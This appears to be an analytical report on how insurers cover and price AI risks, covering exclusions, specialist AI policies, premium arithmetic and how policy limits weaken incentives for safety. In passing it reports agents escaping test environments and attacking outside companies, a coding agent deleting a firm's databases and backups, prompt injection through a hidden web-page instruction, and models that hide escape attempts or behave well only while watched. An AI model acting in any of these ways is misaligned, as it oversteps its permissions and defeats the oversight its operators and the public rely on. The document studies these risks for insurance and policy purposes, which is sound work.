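For the worst accidents, exclusions that insurers wrote for other reasons, mainly war exclusions, may matter more than the new AI exclusions. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that insurers could not use a war exclusion to deny the drug company Merck's claims from NotPetya, a cyberattack that the US government blames on Russia. Insurers have since been rewriting these clauses. One wording that Big "I" quotes excludes war and warlike actions "regardless of the means used, including cyber means". Disputes will continue, because governments often attack through proxies and insurers may struggle to prove who gave the order.

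Ordinary liability policies also exclude nuclear harm, so a developer whose model contributed to a reactor accident could not rely on its general liability cover. Cyber policies commonly exclude losses from failures of electricity, telephone and internet networks that the policyholder does not control, because one failure could affect all of an insurer's customers.

Under these clauses, businesses that lost income in the blackout from the power grid attack described earlier would probably get nothing from their cyber policies, whoever was behind the attack. If the war exclusion also applied to the developer's liability policies, insurers would owe nothing on them, even if they had sold a $20 billion tower of coverage.

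### When an agent breaks into another company

Insurers wrote cyber policies with human hackers in mind. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside companies without direct human instruction, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. The incidents caused no reported damage. But suppose one of the victims had lost $20 million while it rebuilt its systems.

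The victim would claim first on its own cyber policy. A policy that requires only unauthorised access would probably pay, because the victim never gave the agent permission to enter its systems. A policy that requires a malicious act by a person is less certain to pay, because the insurer could argue that the agent is not a person and that nobody at the developer meant any harm.

The victim, or an insurer that had paid it, could then sue the developer. The developer would have trouble finding a policy that fits:

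- Its general liability policy covers damage to tangible property, and standard forms do not treat electronic data as tangible.
- Its errors and omissions policy covers mistakes in work for customers, but an internal test has no customer.
- Its cyber policy covers failures of its own security. The developer would have to argue that this includes failing to keep an agent in, even though nobody unauthorised got into its systems.

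A broad AI exclusion in any of these policies would remove any remaining argument for coverage under that policy. Trout's example of an accident that insurers could help prevent closely resembles this one. A developer could hold all the usual policies and still be uninsured for such an accident.

The case of PocketOS, a software company, is even harder to fit under a cyber policy. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production databases and backups in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine reports that there was no attack or malware, and that the agent used valid credentials with excessive permissions. PocketOS could argue that the agent exceeded its authority by breaking its safety rules, but the insurer could answer that the company had given the agent that access.

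An insurer could avoid both arguments by defining the insured event as an AI system acting outside the limits its operator set, whether or not its credentials were valid. Cowbell, an American insurer, plans to offer a similar policy to small and medium-sized businesses from January 2027. It will cover agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

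Most established cyber insurers are clarifying their policy wording rather than excluding AI. Some have added endorsements confirming that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure. QBE treats AI as amplifying existing cyber risks, and Beazley says it is developing new cover as new risks emerge. But executives told Reuters that parts of the industry were discussing two exclusions. One would exclude events in which a single model causes losses at many organisations. The other would exclude losses from an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event. Cyber insurers seem willing to cover AI losses that resemble those they already know.

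### What the specialist policies leave out

A few insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI losses. Munich Re has sold one, aiSure, since 2018. As Leung and colleagues describe it, a company that sells an AI tool guarantees its performance to customers, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. This arrangement suits a model that slowly becomes less accurate as conditions change, but it does not provide open-ended cover for harm to strangers.

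Armilla, a start-up backed by insurers at Lloyd's, sells liability policies that cover AI errors such as hallucinations. It raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to an audit against its own standard. Testudo covers injuries, property damage, defamation, copyright claims and financial losses caused by generative AI output.

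Testudo designed its policy for businesses that use other companies' models. Before its launch, it told Big "I" that it would not yet insure AI developers or companies that customise foundation models, because technology errors and omissions policies already covered them. That reason weakens as insurers add AI exclusions to those policies.

Other restrictions would be awkward for a frontier developer even if an insurer agreed to cover it. According to Bloomberg Law, some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A developer that trains new models all year would have to keep updating the list, and an experimental model might escape before the developer listed it. Some policies also exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Anthropic admits in its share-offering documents that developers cannot fully control what their models do,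 so an insurer could invoke this exclusion for almost any frontier model.

Marketing material may make these products look broader than they are. Leung and colleagues found that AIUC's product pages named 44 of the 55 threats on their list and Munich Re's named 12. They counted each named threat as covered, but they warn that the policies themselves would probably cover far fewer. They also found no public product that covers the accumulated claims from one model failing at thousands of companies.

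### Can exclusions lead to safer developers?

When an insurer excludes all AI accidents, its policies contain no safety conditions for them. The insurer has no reason to ask how a developer tests its models, and it has no cover to withdraw if the tests are poor.

Silent cover also imposes few AI safety conditions at present. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. Excluding AI from their policies therefore removes few existing safety conditions, but it also removes the insurers' own reason to start writing them.

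Supporters of exclusions can reply that specialist insurers will take over the risk and ask harder questions. Lam argues that, without exclusions, underwriters might refuse some customers altogether. The specialist market shows signs of developing this way. AIUC relies on an audit, Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance, and Beazley's underwriters ask about AI governance as a condition of cover. Analysts at Insuraviews expect some future exclusions to restore cover for AI use that a customer discloses and allows others to audit. Unlike a blanket exclusion, this would let customers regain cover by being more open.

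For businesses that use AI, the reply is plausible, though specialist cover has not yet filled the gap. Trades Coverage found no standalone product from state-licensed insurers to replace what contractors lose, and Testudo promised not to subject its customers to invasive audits. When insurers do ask questions, they may ask the wrong ones for a developer. Hopkins suggests asking who checks an AI system's output, what training its users have had and how the system resists cyberattacks. These questions suit an accountancy firm with a chatbot, but an insurer could not learn from the answers whether a new frontier model can break out of its test environment.

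The reply is much weaker for frontier developers. Their exposure is far larger than the limits of specialist policies, and the richest can afford to go without cover, in which case no insurer inspects them.

A law requiring developers to hold liability insurance would not necessarily ensure that the insurance covered AI. Gallagher warns that public agencies often require contractors to carry standard general liability policies without realising that a new endorsement may exclude AI claims. A frontier developer could likewise meet a $500 million requirement with policies that exclude claims arising from almost everything it makes.

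## Telling which AI risks can be priced

If a law closed that gap by requiring policies that actually cover AI accidents, insurers would have to price them. They can set premiums fairly well for some accidents, but for others any premium would be little better than a guess.

### Berliner's criteria and three accidents

In 1982 the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner proposed eight criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Leung and colleagues list them as the randomness of the loss, the largest possible loss, the average loss per event, the exposure to loss, the information gap between insurer and customer, the premium, the limits on cover, and whether the cover fits with public policy. For AI, Leung and colleagues use six criteria. One is the independence of losses, which Berliner's list does not include by name. Accumulation risk undermines that independence.

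The table applies the six criteria to three accidents. Leung and colleagues scored the first two but not the third, a mass-casualty event, so the last column is a judgment based on the same criteria.

| Criterion | A chatbot makes a false statement | A model used by thousands of firms develops a fault | Attackers use AI to kill many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss happens by chance | Yes | Yes | Partly |
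| Insurers can estimate its likelihood and cost | Yes | Partly | No |
| Losses are independent | Yes | No | No |
| The largest loss has a ceiling | Yes | No | No |
| Customers can afford an adequate premium | Yes | No | No |
| The policyholder does not cause it on purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. The loss was small and accidental, and human staff make similar mistakes, so an insurer can use past claims to estimate the cost of such an error. An error at one airline also does not normally cause errors at others.

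An error in one airline's chatbot could also appear in another's if both used the same model. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found the model sycophantic. If an update like that made a model invent refund policies, thousands of companies would face claims like the one against Air Canada in the same week. An insurer therefore needs to ask where the error came from before classifying a false statement as insurable.

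Model providers publish reports on their outages, which give insurers some basis for estimating how often shared models fail. Severity is harder to estimate. Insurers can relate a hurricane's wind speed to damage, but Leung and colleagues point out that a model failure has no obvious comparable scale. They also expect that no customer would pay a premium large enough to cover the worst case.

For mass-casualty attacks, insurers don't have even the limited data that outage reports provide. Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone, so losses from an engineered pandemic could exceed any ceiling an insurer might set. Attackers would also choose when to strike and adapt to defences, which makes the losses less random than those from a storm.

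An insurer could still sell a small slice of this risk. If an attack would certainly cost more than a $50 million limit, the insurer needs to know only the chance of having to pay, not whether the damage would be $1 billion or $1 trillion. But that chance could be 1 in 1,000 a year, which makes the expected annual claim $50,000, or 1 in 50, which makes it $1 million.

### How the market sorts AI threats

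Leung and colleagues compared AI threats with insurance products and exclusions, producing 1,430 combinations. Three people independently coded each combination from public documents as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position. AI models helped them find sources. They settled disagreements by discussion and chose the more cautious code if they could not agree. They found 243 combinations covered, 127 silent and 91 excluded. The other 969 had no public position or did not apply, often because the product had nothing to do with the threat.

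They then sorted the threats into four groups. Several products explicitly cover false statements, copyright infringement, data leaks and model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change). Other threats, such as attacks that run up a company's computing bill, fall mostly under silent cover. Some insurers exclude another group of threats, which Leung and colleagues treat as a choice by those insurers, since others cover many of the same threats.

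The last group lies outside conventional insurance and contains three threats:

- An AI agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send messages out. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page and have the agent send the data. Leung and colleagues would remove one of the three abilities before thinking about insurance.
- A company exaggerates what its AI can do. Insurers have long refused to cover deliberate misstatements.
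- Many companies depend on one model, so its failure produces claims from all of them. Leung and colleagues regard this as the only new problem of the three.

The study is good evidence of what insurers offer, but weaker evidence of what they can price accurately. It calls the covered threats insurable partly because several companies quote prices for them, but those prices could be wrong. None of the specialist AI products in the study has a published claims record, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling theirs for less than two years.

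A companion paper, *Coverage Without Casualties?*, compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Leung and colleagues report that seven products covered model drift, which accounted for none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift rarely makes the news, so the public record surely undercounts it. Still, the mismatch suggests that insurers began by covering what they could measure and define in a contract.

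### How an insurer builds a price

The first part of a premium is the expected loss, which is the average total cost of claims per year. Trout and colleagues calculate it for AI as usage times probability times severity. If a company's chatbot has 10 million conversations a year, one in a million leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $20,000, the company can expect ten claims a year and an expected loss of $200,000.

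The insurer then adds a charge for the risk that its estimate is too low, the cost of the capital it must hold for a bad year, and expenses such as salaries and brokers' commissions. These additions might be modest for the chatbot because it produces a steady flow of small claims.

For a rare catastrophe, the cost of capital can far exceed the insurer's other costs. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion, and an accident that would use up the whole limit has a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $5 million a year, but the insurer needs $1 billion available in the year the accident happens. Solvency rules such as the European Union's Solvency II typically require an insurer to survive a 1-in-200-year loss.

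Suppose this is the insurer's only policy and its investors want 10 percent a year on the $1 billion. The insurer can keep the money in government bonds that pay 4 percent, so the premium has to supply the other 6 percent, or $60 million. Suppose too that the insurer thinks the true chance could equally well be 1 in 100, which raises its average estimate of the loss to $7.5 million. If expenses take a tenth of the premium, the price looks like this:

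| Part of the premium | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Expected loss | $5 million |
| Charge for uncertainty | $2.5 million |
| Cost of capital | $60 million |
| Expenses | $7.5 million |
| Total | $75 million |

The developer would pay $75 million, which is 7.5 percent of the $1 billion limit and 15 times the expected loss. These rates are illustrative, but the result is close to what insurers have told Trout they might charge frontier developers, which is 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. Cyber premiums usually range from 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit.

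The insurer's average estimate is one accident in 133 years, and most of the $75 million premium pays investors for keeping their money at risk. A policymaker who saw the premium might wrongly conclude that the insurer expected an accident every 13 years.

The same policy would be much cheaper from an insurer with 100 such policies on unrelated risks. That insurer would expect one loss every two years and would hardly ever face more than three in one year. It could meet the 1-in-200-year standard with about $3 billion, or $30 million per policy. The cost of capital would fall to $1.8 million per policy and the premium to about $10 million.

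Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and one discovery about how to break AI safeguards could affect them all. An insurer could spread the risk by combining their policies with hurricane and earthquake cover, so a real premium would probably fall between $10 million and $75 million. But this hardly helps if one AI loss could be larger than everything else the insurer covers, because each new AI policy increases the possible catastrophic loss faster than it increases premium income.

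Taken literally, the 1-in-200-year standard would also let an insurer whose only large risk was a 1-in-300-year accident hold no capital against it. A requirement for catastrophe cover should therefore make insurers show that they can pay the full limit, however unlikely the claim.

### Why claims history goes out of date

AI claims data quickly become outdated because the length of the tasks that agents can complete is doubling about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. Claims can take a year or more to reach an insurer's pricing models. If they take a year and the next policy runs for another, task length will have doubled six times by the time the policy ends, and agents will be handling tasks 64 times as long as those behind the data. The claims will then come from products that customers no longer use, although longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous.

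New AI abilities also create new kinds of loss. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. An insurer could not have estimated the cost of misusing such a model from AI claims made in 2025, even with a perfect record of them.

Some failures are never recorded. An agent can keep producing plausible but wrong work without crashing, so its owner may not notice. Public incident databases also rarely include the dollar cost of an incident, which insurers need to estimate severity.

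### What insurers can use instead

For rare accidents, an insurer can build a causal model by breaking the accident into steps and estimating the chance of each. Suppose a developer's experimental AI model has a 20 percent chance each year of trying to escape from a test. If it tries, monitoring has a 10 percent chance of missing the attempt, and an undetected model has a 25 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage. Multiplying the three gives a 0.5 percent chance of that loss each year, or 1 in 200.

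These numbers are invented, but the method gives insurers something to inspect. If better monitoring halved the chance of missing an attempt, the expected loss would fall from $5 million to $2.5 million, and the insurer could discount the premium. The insurer could not base that discount on claims data, because no such claim has ever been made.

Estimating each step separately can understate the risk, because a model clever enough to attempt an escape may also be good at hiding it. If monitoring misses half of the serious attempts instead of a tenth, the yearly chance rises to 2.5 percent. An insurer should therefore test monitoring against models that are actively trying to evade it.

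Insurers also need to agree on which losses to include when they estimate a scenario's total. Trout collected estimates of losses from a catastrophic cyberattack on the United States that ranged from $23.8 billion to $1.1 trillion. The low estimate was for insured losses and the high one for damage to the whole economy over five years. He thinks the estimates may agree to within a factor of ten after adjusting for such differences, which would still be the difference between a $7.5 million premium and a $75 million one.

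For frequent failures, Trout and colleagues propose using test scores as "quasi-actuarial data". An insurer would run a customer's AI system through thousands of realistic tasks and count its mistakes to estimate the probability of failure. It would also hire people to attack the system (red teaming) to estimate how severe the harm could be.

Suppose a chatbot makes 20 harmful false statements in 100,000 test conversations, or one in 5,000. If older claims suggest that one in 200 such statements leads to a payout, the insurer can expect one claim per million conversations, the figure used in the pricing example. The test measures only the first rate, so the insurer still needs claims or legal experience to estimate the second.

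Tests can reveal differences between AI products that a table of past claims would group together. Trout and colleagues cite researchers who tried to extract copyrighted books from models of similar ability and age. The results varied widely, apparently because some developers had much better safeguards. Insurers could also price by usage, as some car insurers price by driving, and Trout and colleagues suggest getting usage data directly from model providers.

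Test scores are much less useful for catastrophes. If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A developer whose model handles a billion requests a day would need to show a far lower rate. Trout and colleagues also claim that red teaming puts an upper bound on severity. This seems too strong, because a failed attack shows only that those testers could not cause worse harm in the time they had.

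For losses with a shared cause, insurers need accumulation models, which estimate how many policies one event would affect and how much each would pay. The event might start with the provider of an AI model, but it could also start with a cloud company, since three of them supply about 60 percent of the computing that AI agents run on. A court ruling that made AI companies liable for more kinds of harm would raise claims across the market, as unexpected changes in American liability law did in the 1980s. Large numbers of agents might also trigger harmful reactions in one another, as trading programs have done in sudden stock market crashes.

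Most application developers reduce these risks by keeping a backup model from another provider, and companies replace AI software so quickly that a hidden flaw may not last long. To judge how much risk remains, an insurer would have to know which customers have a working backup and which agents interact with one another. Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks such dependencies systematically, and guess that no more than fifty people worldwide study failures among interacting agents full-time.

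### Are AI incidents becoming rarer?

An insurer pricing by usage would like an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. The July 2026 blueprint by Trout and colleagues includes AIUC's attempt at one. AIUC combines public incident reports, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic into an index of incidents. Its second index, which measures usage, combines numbers of users, messages and tokens (the units of text that models process) with business spending on AI.

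Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80 percent over the period. AIUC recalculated this ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two of the data series each time, and it fell in 44 of them. The exception used only the companies' own enforcement figures, which were incomplete for 2023.

These checks show that the result doesn't depend on any single series, but they can't correct a bias that many of the series share. For instance, journalists may stop reporting incidents as they become routine, and companies may settle disputes before anyone sues. The incident index mixes actual harm with harm that companies prevented, for example by banning accounts, and it has only three yearly data points. Most of the usage data concern consumers, while insurers mainly cover businesses.

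The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's enforcement figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of enforcement to messages fell by about 12 percent. Better detection may have raised the enforcement figures and hidden some progress, but using the 80 percent figure to justify a large discount would still be a considerable risk.

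Insurers also pay for all the incidents their customers have, regardless of how many uses produced them, so a chatbot could become safer per conversation while its insurer's expected claims rose. The incident index almost quadrupled in two years. It doesn't measure severity, and Trout and colleagues believe that the worst losses are growing.

### How insurers priced earlier catastrophes

Trout reviewed how insurers priced cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism, mainly by looking at loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. He treats 40 to 60 percent as a normal target. A ratio above 90 percent suggests insurers charged too little or had unusually heavy claims, and one below 40 percent suggests they charged too much.

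The NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion in insured losses in 2017, yet American cyber insurers had a loss ratio of only 32.4 percent that year. The faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports found no large rise in premiums afterwards. Trout concludes that insurers had allowed for disasters of this size.

The 2017 loss ratio of 32.4 percent is limited evidence that insurers could price cyber risk. By Trout's own standard, it suggests that they were overcharging, and insurers who overcharge can survive a bad year without knowing how likely it was. The ratio also leaves out NotPetya claims made under other kinds of policies, which insurers had never meant to cover cyberattacks. Merck's disputed claims, for example, were on its property policies.

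Loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers raised their prices. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent people home to work on poorly secured computers. The later blueprint, with Trout as lead author, puts more weight on ransomware and suggests that insurers could have reduced the losses by requiring multi-factor authentication earlier. In 2020 the gap in loss ratios between the best-performing quarter of the market and the worst widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. This suggests that the losses were partly foreseeable, since careful insurers would otherwise have had less of an advantage.

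Life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well because they had long modelled epidemics and Solvency II made them hold capital for one. Insurers selling business-interruption cover, which replaces income when a company has to close, took heavy losses. They had not expected governments to shut whole economies for months. Many also believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them.

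Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars without changing this. The 2001 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. Many insurers then stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices steeply, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover.

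Modelling firms now sell estimates of terrorism risk, and insurers charge some industries more than others. Underwriters have told Trout that the models are very uncertain but better than nothing. These newer prices are hard to judge because no attack on the scale of 2001 has tested them and a government backstop covers part of the largest losses.

### Recognised and unrecognised risks

Trout concludes from this history that insurers price a risk competently when they recognise it, even if they are unsure of its likelihood and cost, and badly when they have not thought of it. He counts cyber catastrophes and pandemic deaths as recognised risks, along with nuclear meltdowns, whose frequency insurers estimated well. He counts lockdowns and the scale of the 2001 attacks as unrecognised, and adds that governments and businesses failed to foresee them too.

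This would be good news for AI, since experts have already described many of the disasters they fear, but the two groups are easier to tell apart after an event than before it. Insurers knew about terrorism before 2001 and charged nothing for covering it. Many business-interruption insurers knew enough about pandemics to think they had excluded them. Life insurers did better because they had modeled the risk and had to hold capital against it. Knowing which AI disasters experts fear therefore won't lead to good prices unless somebody estimates the cost of each and insurers hold capital for it.

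A good loss ratio can also hide the crude pricing that Schwarcz and Wolff criticise in cyber insurance, because an insurer that charges careful and careless companies the same can still collect enough in total to pay its claims. Trout accepts the point but argues that crude prices still help. A premium that rises with a developer's size gives the developer a reason to deploy less, though not to deploy more carefully.

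Policy limits and exclusions make the whole record look better than it is, as Trout acknowledges for cyber and nuclear insurance. When a business with cyber insurance suffers a breach, insurers cover only 28 percent of the loss on average. Across the economy, they cover between 1 and 10 percent of cyber losses. The SolarWinds attack of 2020, which alarmed the American government, hardly affected insurers because most of the losses were uninsured.

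A healthy loss ratio shows that insurers charged enough for the losses they agreed to pay. An insurer with a $50 million limit could make money from AI policies for decades without estimating the cost of a $100 billion accident.

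## What a policy limit does to the incentive for safety

An insurer with a $2 billion limit pays $2 billion whether an accident costs $2 billion or $200 billion. If X is the loss and L the limit, it pays min(X, L), which means the smaller of the two. (The examples below assume that the developer owes the whole loss and that the policy has no retention or exclusions.)

The insurer therefore values a safety measure only by how much it lowers the average payout, which is the average of min(X, L), where X is the loss and L is the policy limit. If the limit is between $2 billion and $10 billion, a measure that shrinks a $2 billion accident to $500 million saves the insurer $1.5 billion, but one that shrinks a $200 billion accident to $10 billion saves it nothing, despite preventing $190 billion of harm.

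Insurers have a stronger interest in preventing large claims than the average cost of those claims suggests. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention, and an insurer will work especially hard to prevent a claim that could bankrupt it. But every loss above the limit leads to a claim of the same size, so the insurer has no greater reason to prevent a larger loss.

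### Developers that cannot pay

A developer's own wealth works like a policy limit. If an uninsured company with assets worth W causes harm X, it can lose at most min(X, W) in court, and its victims bear the rest. The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard analysis of such judgment-proof companies in 1986.

Suppose a start-up with $1 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident. The average harm is $100 million a year, but the start-up can expect to pay only $10 million of it. A safety programme that costs $20 million a year would halve the chance of the accident. That would prevent $50 million of harm a year on average, but it would save the start-up only $5 million, so the start-up won't buy it.

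Compulsory insurance can fix this if the limit is high enough. With $10 billion of cover, an insurer that prices the risk accurately would charge a start-up $50 million less if it had the programme. With $2 billion of cover, the discount would be only $10 million. The start-up would also save $5 million on its own account, but the total of $15 million is still too little. It would buy the programme only if the law required more than $3 billion of cover. It would not choose that much cover voluntarily, because it would be paying to insure losses that now fall on other people.

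Reddy argues in a blog post about lessons from nuclear power that once a company's liability exceeds what it can pay, spending more on safety no longer lowers its expected costs. For a start-up with $1 billion, this is true of spending that would only reduce an accident's damage from $10 billion to $5 billion, since either would bankrupt it. But spending that makes the accident less likely still protects the start-up's $1 billion.

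Randolph Beard complicated the simple model by pointing out that having few assets makes some precautions cheaper, because a company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on them anyway. This hardly matters for rare disasters. If the accident has a 1 percent chance of happening, the start-up's precautions are effectively about 1 percent cheaper.

Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric added that a bankrupt company's owners also lose its future profits. The owners may take more care than the simple model predicts, and even more than is efficient, if lawsuits are the main threat to the company's survival, but they take less if the main threat is running out of money. Trout thinks running out of money is the main threat for many AI start-ups, because one that falls behind its rivals can lose its investors long before it has a catastrophic accident.

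### How much of the tail a limit removes

The effect of a policy limit depends on how much of the expected loss comes from rare, very large losses. The following example is only illustrative, because there have been too few large AI losses to estimate their distribution.

Suppose every incident costs at least m = $100 million, and the chance that an incident costs more than x is (m/x)^a. This is a Pareto distribution, which people often use for wealth and natural disasters because it allows for rare, enormous values. The exponent a sets how quickly large losses become rare. Losses above $10 billion are a tenth as common as losses above $1 billion when a = 1, and a fifth as common when a = 0.7. Any loss above $1 trillion counts as $1 trillion, since otherwise the average would be infinite in both cases.

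To find the insurer's average payment per incident, add up the chance that it has to pay each successive dollar. It always pays the first $100 million. After that, the chance of paying the next dollar falls along the curve until the payment reaches the limit. For any limit of at least m, the total is

m[1 + ((L/m)^(1−a) − 1)/(1−a)], or m[1 + ln(L/m)] when a = 1.

Setting L at $1 trillion gives the average loss itself, which is about $1 billion per incident when a = 1 and $5 billion when a = 0.7. Dividing the insurer's average payment by that figure gives its share of the expected loss:

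| Limit | a = 1.5 (thin tail) | a = 1 | a = 0.7 (fat tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 62% | 21% | 5% |
| $2 billion | 86% | 39% | 12% |
| $20 billion | 96% | 62% | 28% |
| $200 billion | 99% | 84% | 60% |

A $2 billion limit gives the insurer a stake in most of the harm if the loss distribution has a thin tail, but if the tail is fat, others would bear almost three-quarters of the expected loss even at Trout's ceiling of $20 billion. Only one incident in 41 would then exceed $20 billion, so for many years the insurer's claims could seem to reflect the full risk even though they left out most of it.

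The $1 trillion cut-off also makes the insurer's share look larger. If losses counted up to $10 trillion, the share at a $20 billion limit would fall to 50 percent when a = 1 and 14 percent when a = 0.7. Anyone who claims that a given limit gives insurers enough at stake should therefore say what tail they assume.

### Monitoring and emergency shutdown

Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance of an incident each year and is considering two safety measures. Better monitoring would halve the chance of any incident. An emergency shutdown plan, agreed in advance with cloud companies, would keep losses from growing past $20 billion but would not prevent incidents. The table shows what each measure would save in an average year.

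| Who saves | Monitoring | Shutdown plan |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together, a = 1 | $51 million | $39 million |
| Insurer with a $20 billion limit, a = 1 | $31 million | $0 |
| Everyone together, a = 0.7 | $252 million | $365 million |
| Insurer with a $20 billion limit, a = 0.7 | $70 million | $0 |

With the fat tail, the shutdown plan prevents more harm than the monitoring, yet the insurer would not give even a one-dollar discount for it. An insurer that knew every probability exactly would make the same decision, so poor data and weak inspections are not the cause.

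An insurer could gain from a change that makes the worst accidents worse. Suppose it persuades its customers to replace their various AI models with a single model that has passed more tests. Failures become rarer, but each one now affects every customer. If policy limits cap what the insurer owes for a shared failure, it may save money while the public faces a larger expected loss.

### Do the same measures prevent small and large losses?

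Trout replies that beyond some amount, more liability no longer increases developers' safety effort. Trout (2024) first made this argument in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, claiming that raising a liability cap far above about $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful and would only reduce their activity. The 2025 article repeats the argument without giving a figure.

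This is partly right, since a developer facing a $200 billion liability presumably already uses every safeguard it knows to be worth the money, and doubling the liability won't create new ones. But $200 billion is ten times his own ceiling for one company's cover and a hundred times the $2 billion his 2025 article suggests as a minimum for a mandate, so the argument doesn't show that incentives have already levelled off at $2 billion.

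Doing less isn't necessarily a bad result, either. Trout argues in the later article that competition may be making developers deploy their products too fast and too widely. If so, higher liability that slowed them down would be useful even if they took no more care with each model.

The reply is strongest when the same measure prevents both small and large losses. An insurer that demands monitoring to avoid $500 million claims also protects the public from $500 billion accidents, although it has no stake in most of that benefit.

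Even then, the insurer will offer a large enough discount only if the measure costs less than it saves the insurer. With a $2 billion limit and a = 1, the monitoring saves the insurer about $20 million a year. The insurer would therefore offer a discount that covers the monitoring if it costs $10 million but not if it costs $40 million, even though $40 million would be worth spending to prevent $51 million of harm. With a = 0.7, the insurer would offer a discount of up to $29 million for monitoring that prevents $252 million of harm.

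Escaping agents are the best example of a risk where the same precautions help prevent both small and very large losses. The agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 caused no reported damage, but an agent that escaped in the same way could cause a great deal. Isolating test systems properly, limiting an agent's permissions and watching for escape attempts would help in both cases. Testing a model update before release is another good example, because the same test can catch an error whether it would affect ten customers or ten thousand.

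Safeguards that prevent small losses from AI-enabled cyberattacks may not prevent catastrophic ones. A model that refuses to write hacking tools will stop many petty criminals, which would save an insurer money on their victims' claims. But a foreign intelligence service might steal the model and remove its safeguards. Protecting the model from such a service costs far more than stopping petty criminals, and an insurer with a small policy limit may not find the extra protection worth a premium discount.

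Safeguards against helping someone build a pandemic pathogen do little to prevent everyday claims over false refund promises, data leaks or deleted databases. An insurer could justify them only by the chance that they save it from paying its full limit once, and for a very rare attack that may not be worth much. The same problem arises with a model that behaves well whenever it is observed and causes harm only when it has a chance to succeed. Training away its minor faults would reduce claims but might leave the dangerous behaviour in place.

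Trout has taken both sides of this question. The 2025 article suggests that preventing insurable catastrophes should also reduce the risk of human extinction, to the extent that the two are correlated. But *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) objected to the law professor Gabriel Weil's proposal for punitive damages, partly because smaller harms that correlate with uninsurable ones might be hard to find. The earlier doubt seems better founded, and correlation would not be enough anyway. More capable models might cause both more expensive coding errors and more dangerous biological advice, but fixing the coding errors would not make the biological advice safer.

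Someone judging an insurance requirement could go through a developer's safeguards one by one and estimate how much each would save if no loss could exceed the policy limit. The insurer has a reason to demand the safeguards that still pay for themselves, but somebody else will have to require the others.

### When the developer can pay

Insurance helps a judgment-proof start-up because it adds money that the start-up doesn't have. A rich developer already has a great deal to lose.

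Trout tested this in 2025 by asking which developers a $20 billion liability would bankrupt. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could pay. He thought most start-ups could not, and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was $3.7 billion, and investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025. Anthropic's recent revenue, scaled up to a full year, was about $2 billion, and its valuation was about $60 billion.

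Both companies have since grown much larger. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In September, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion that month.

Victims can't rely on a company's valuation for compensation, because investors could mark it down the day after a disaster. But Anthropic held $131.7 billion in June, several times the $20 billion liability in Trout's test, even if it needs much of that money for other bills. The doubt about who could pay is now mainly about smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere, whose annualised revenues in 2025 were about $30 million and $100 million respectively.

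The table shows how much a start-up with $1 billion and a developer with Anthropic's $131.7 billion would each save in an average year by adopting the monitoring. It assumes a = 1 and the same 10 percent chance of an incident. The insurance pays first, and the developer then pays from its own assets until they run out.

| Insurance | Start-up with $1 billion | Developer with $131.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
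| None | $17 million | $41 million |
| $2 billion of cover, with a full discount for monitoring | $22 million | $41 million |
| $2 billion of cover, with no discount | $2 million | $21 million |

For the rich developer, perfectly priced insurance adds less than $100,000 a year to the incentive for safety, because the pricing does little more than offset the moral hazard that the coverage creates. If the insurer charges the same premium with or without the monitoring, as cyber insurers often do regardless of a customer's security, the policy halves the incentive the developer would have without insurance.

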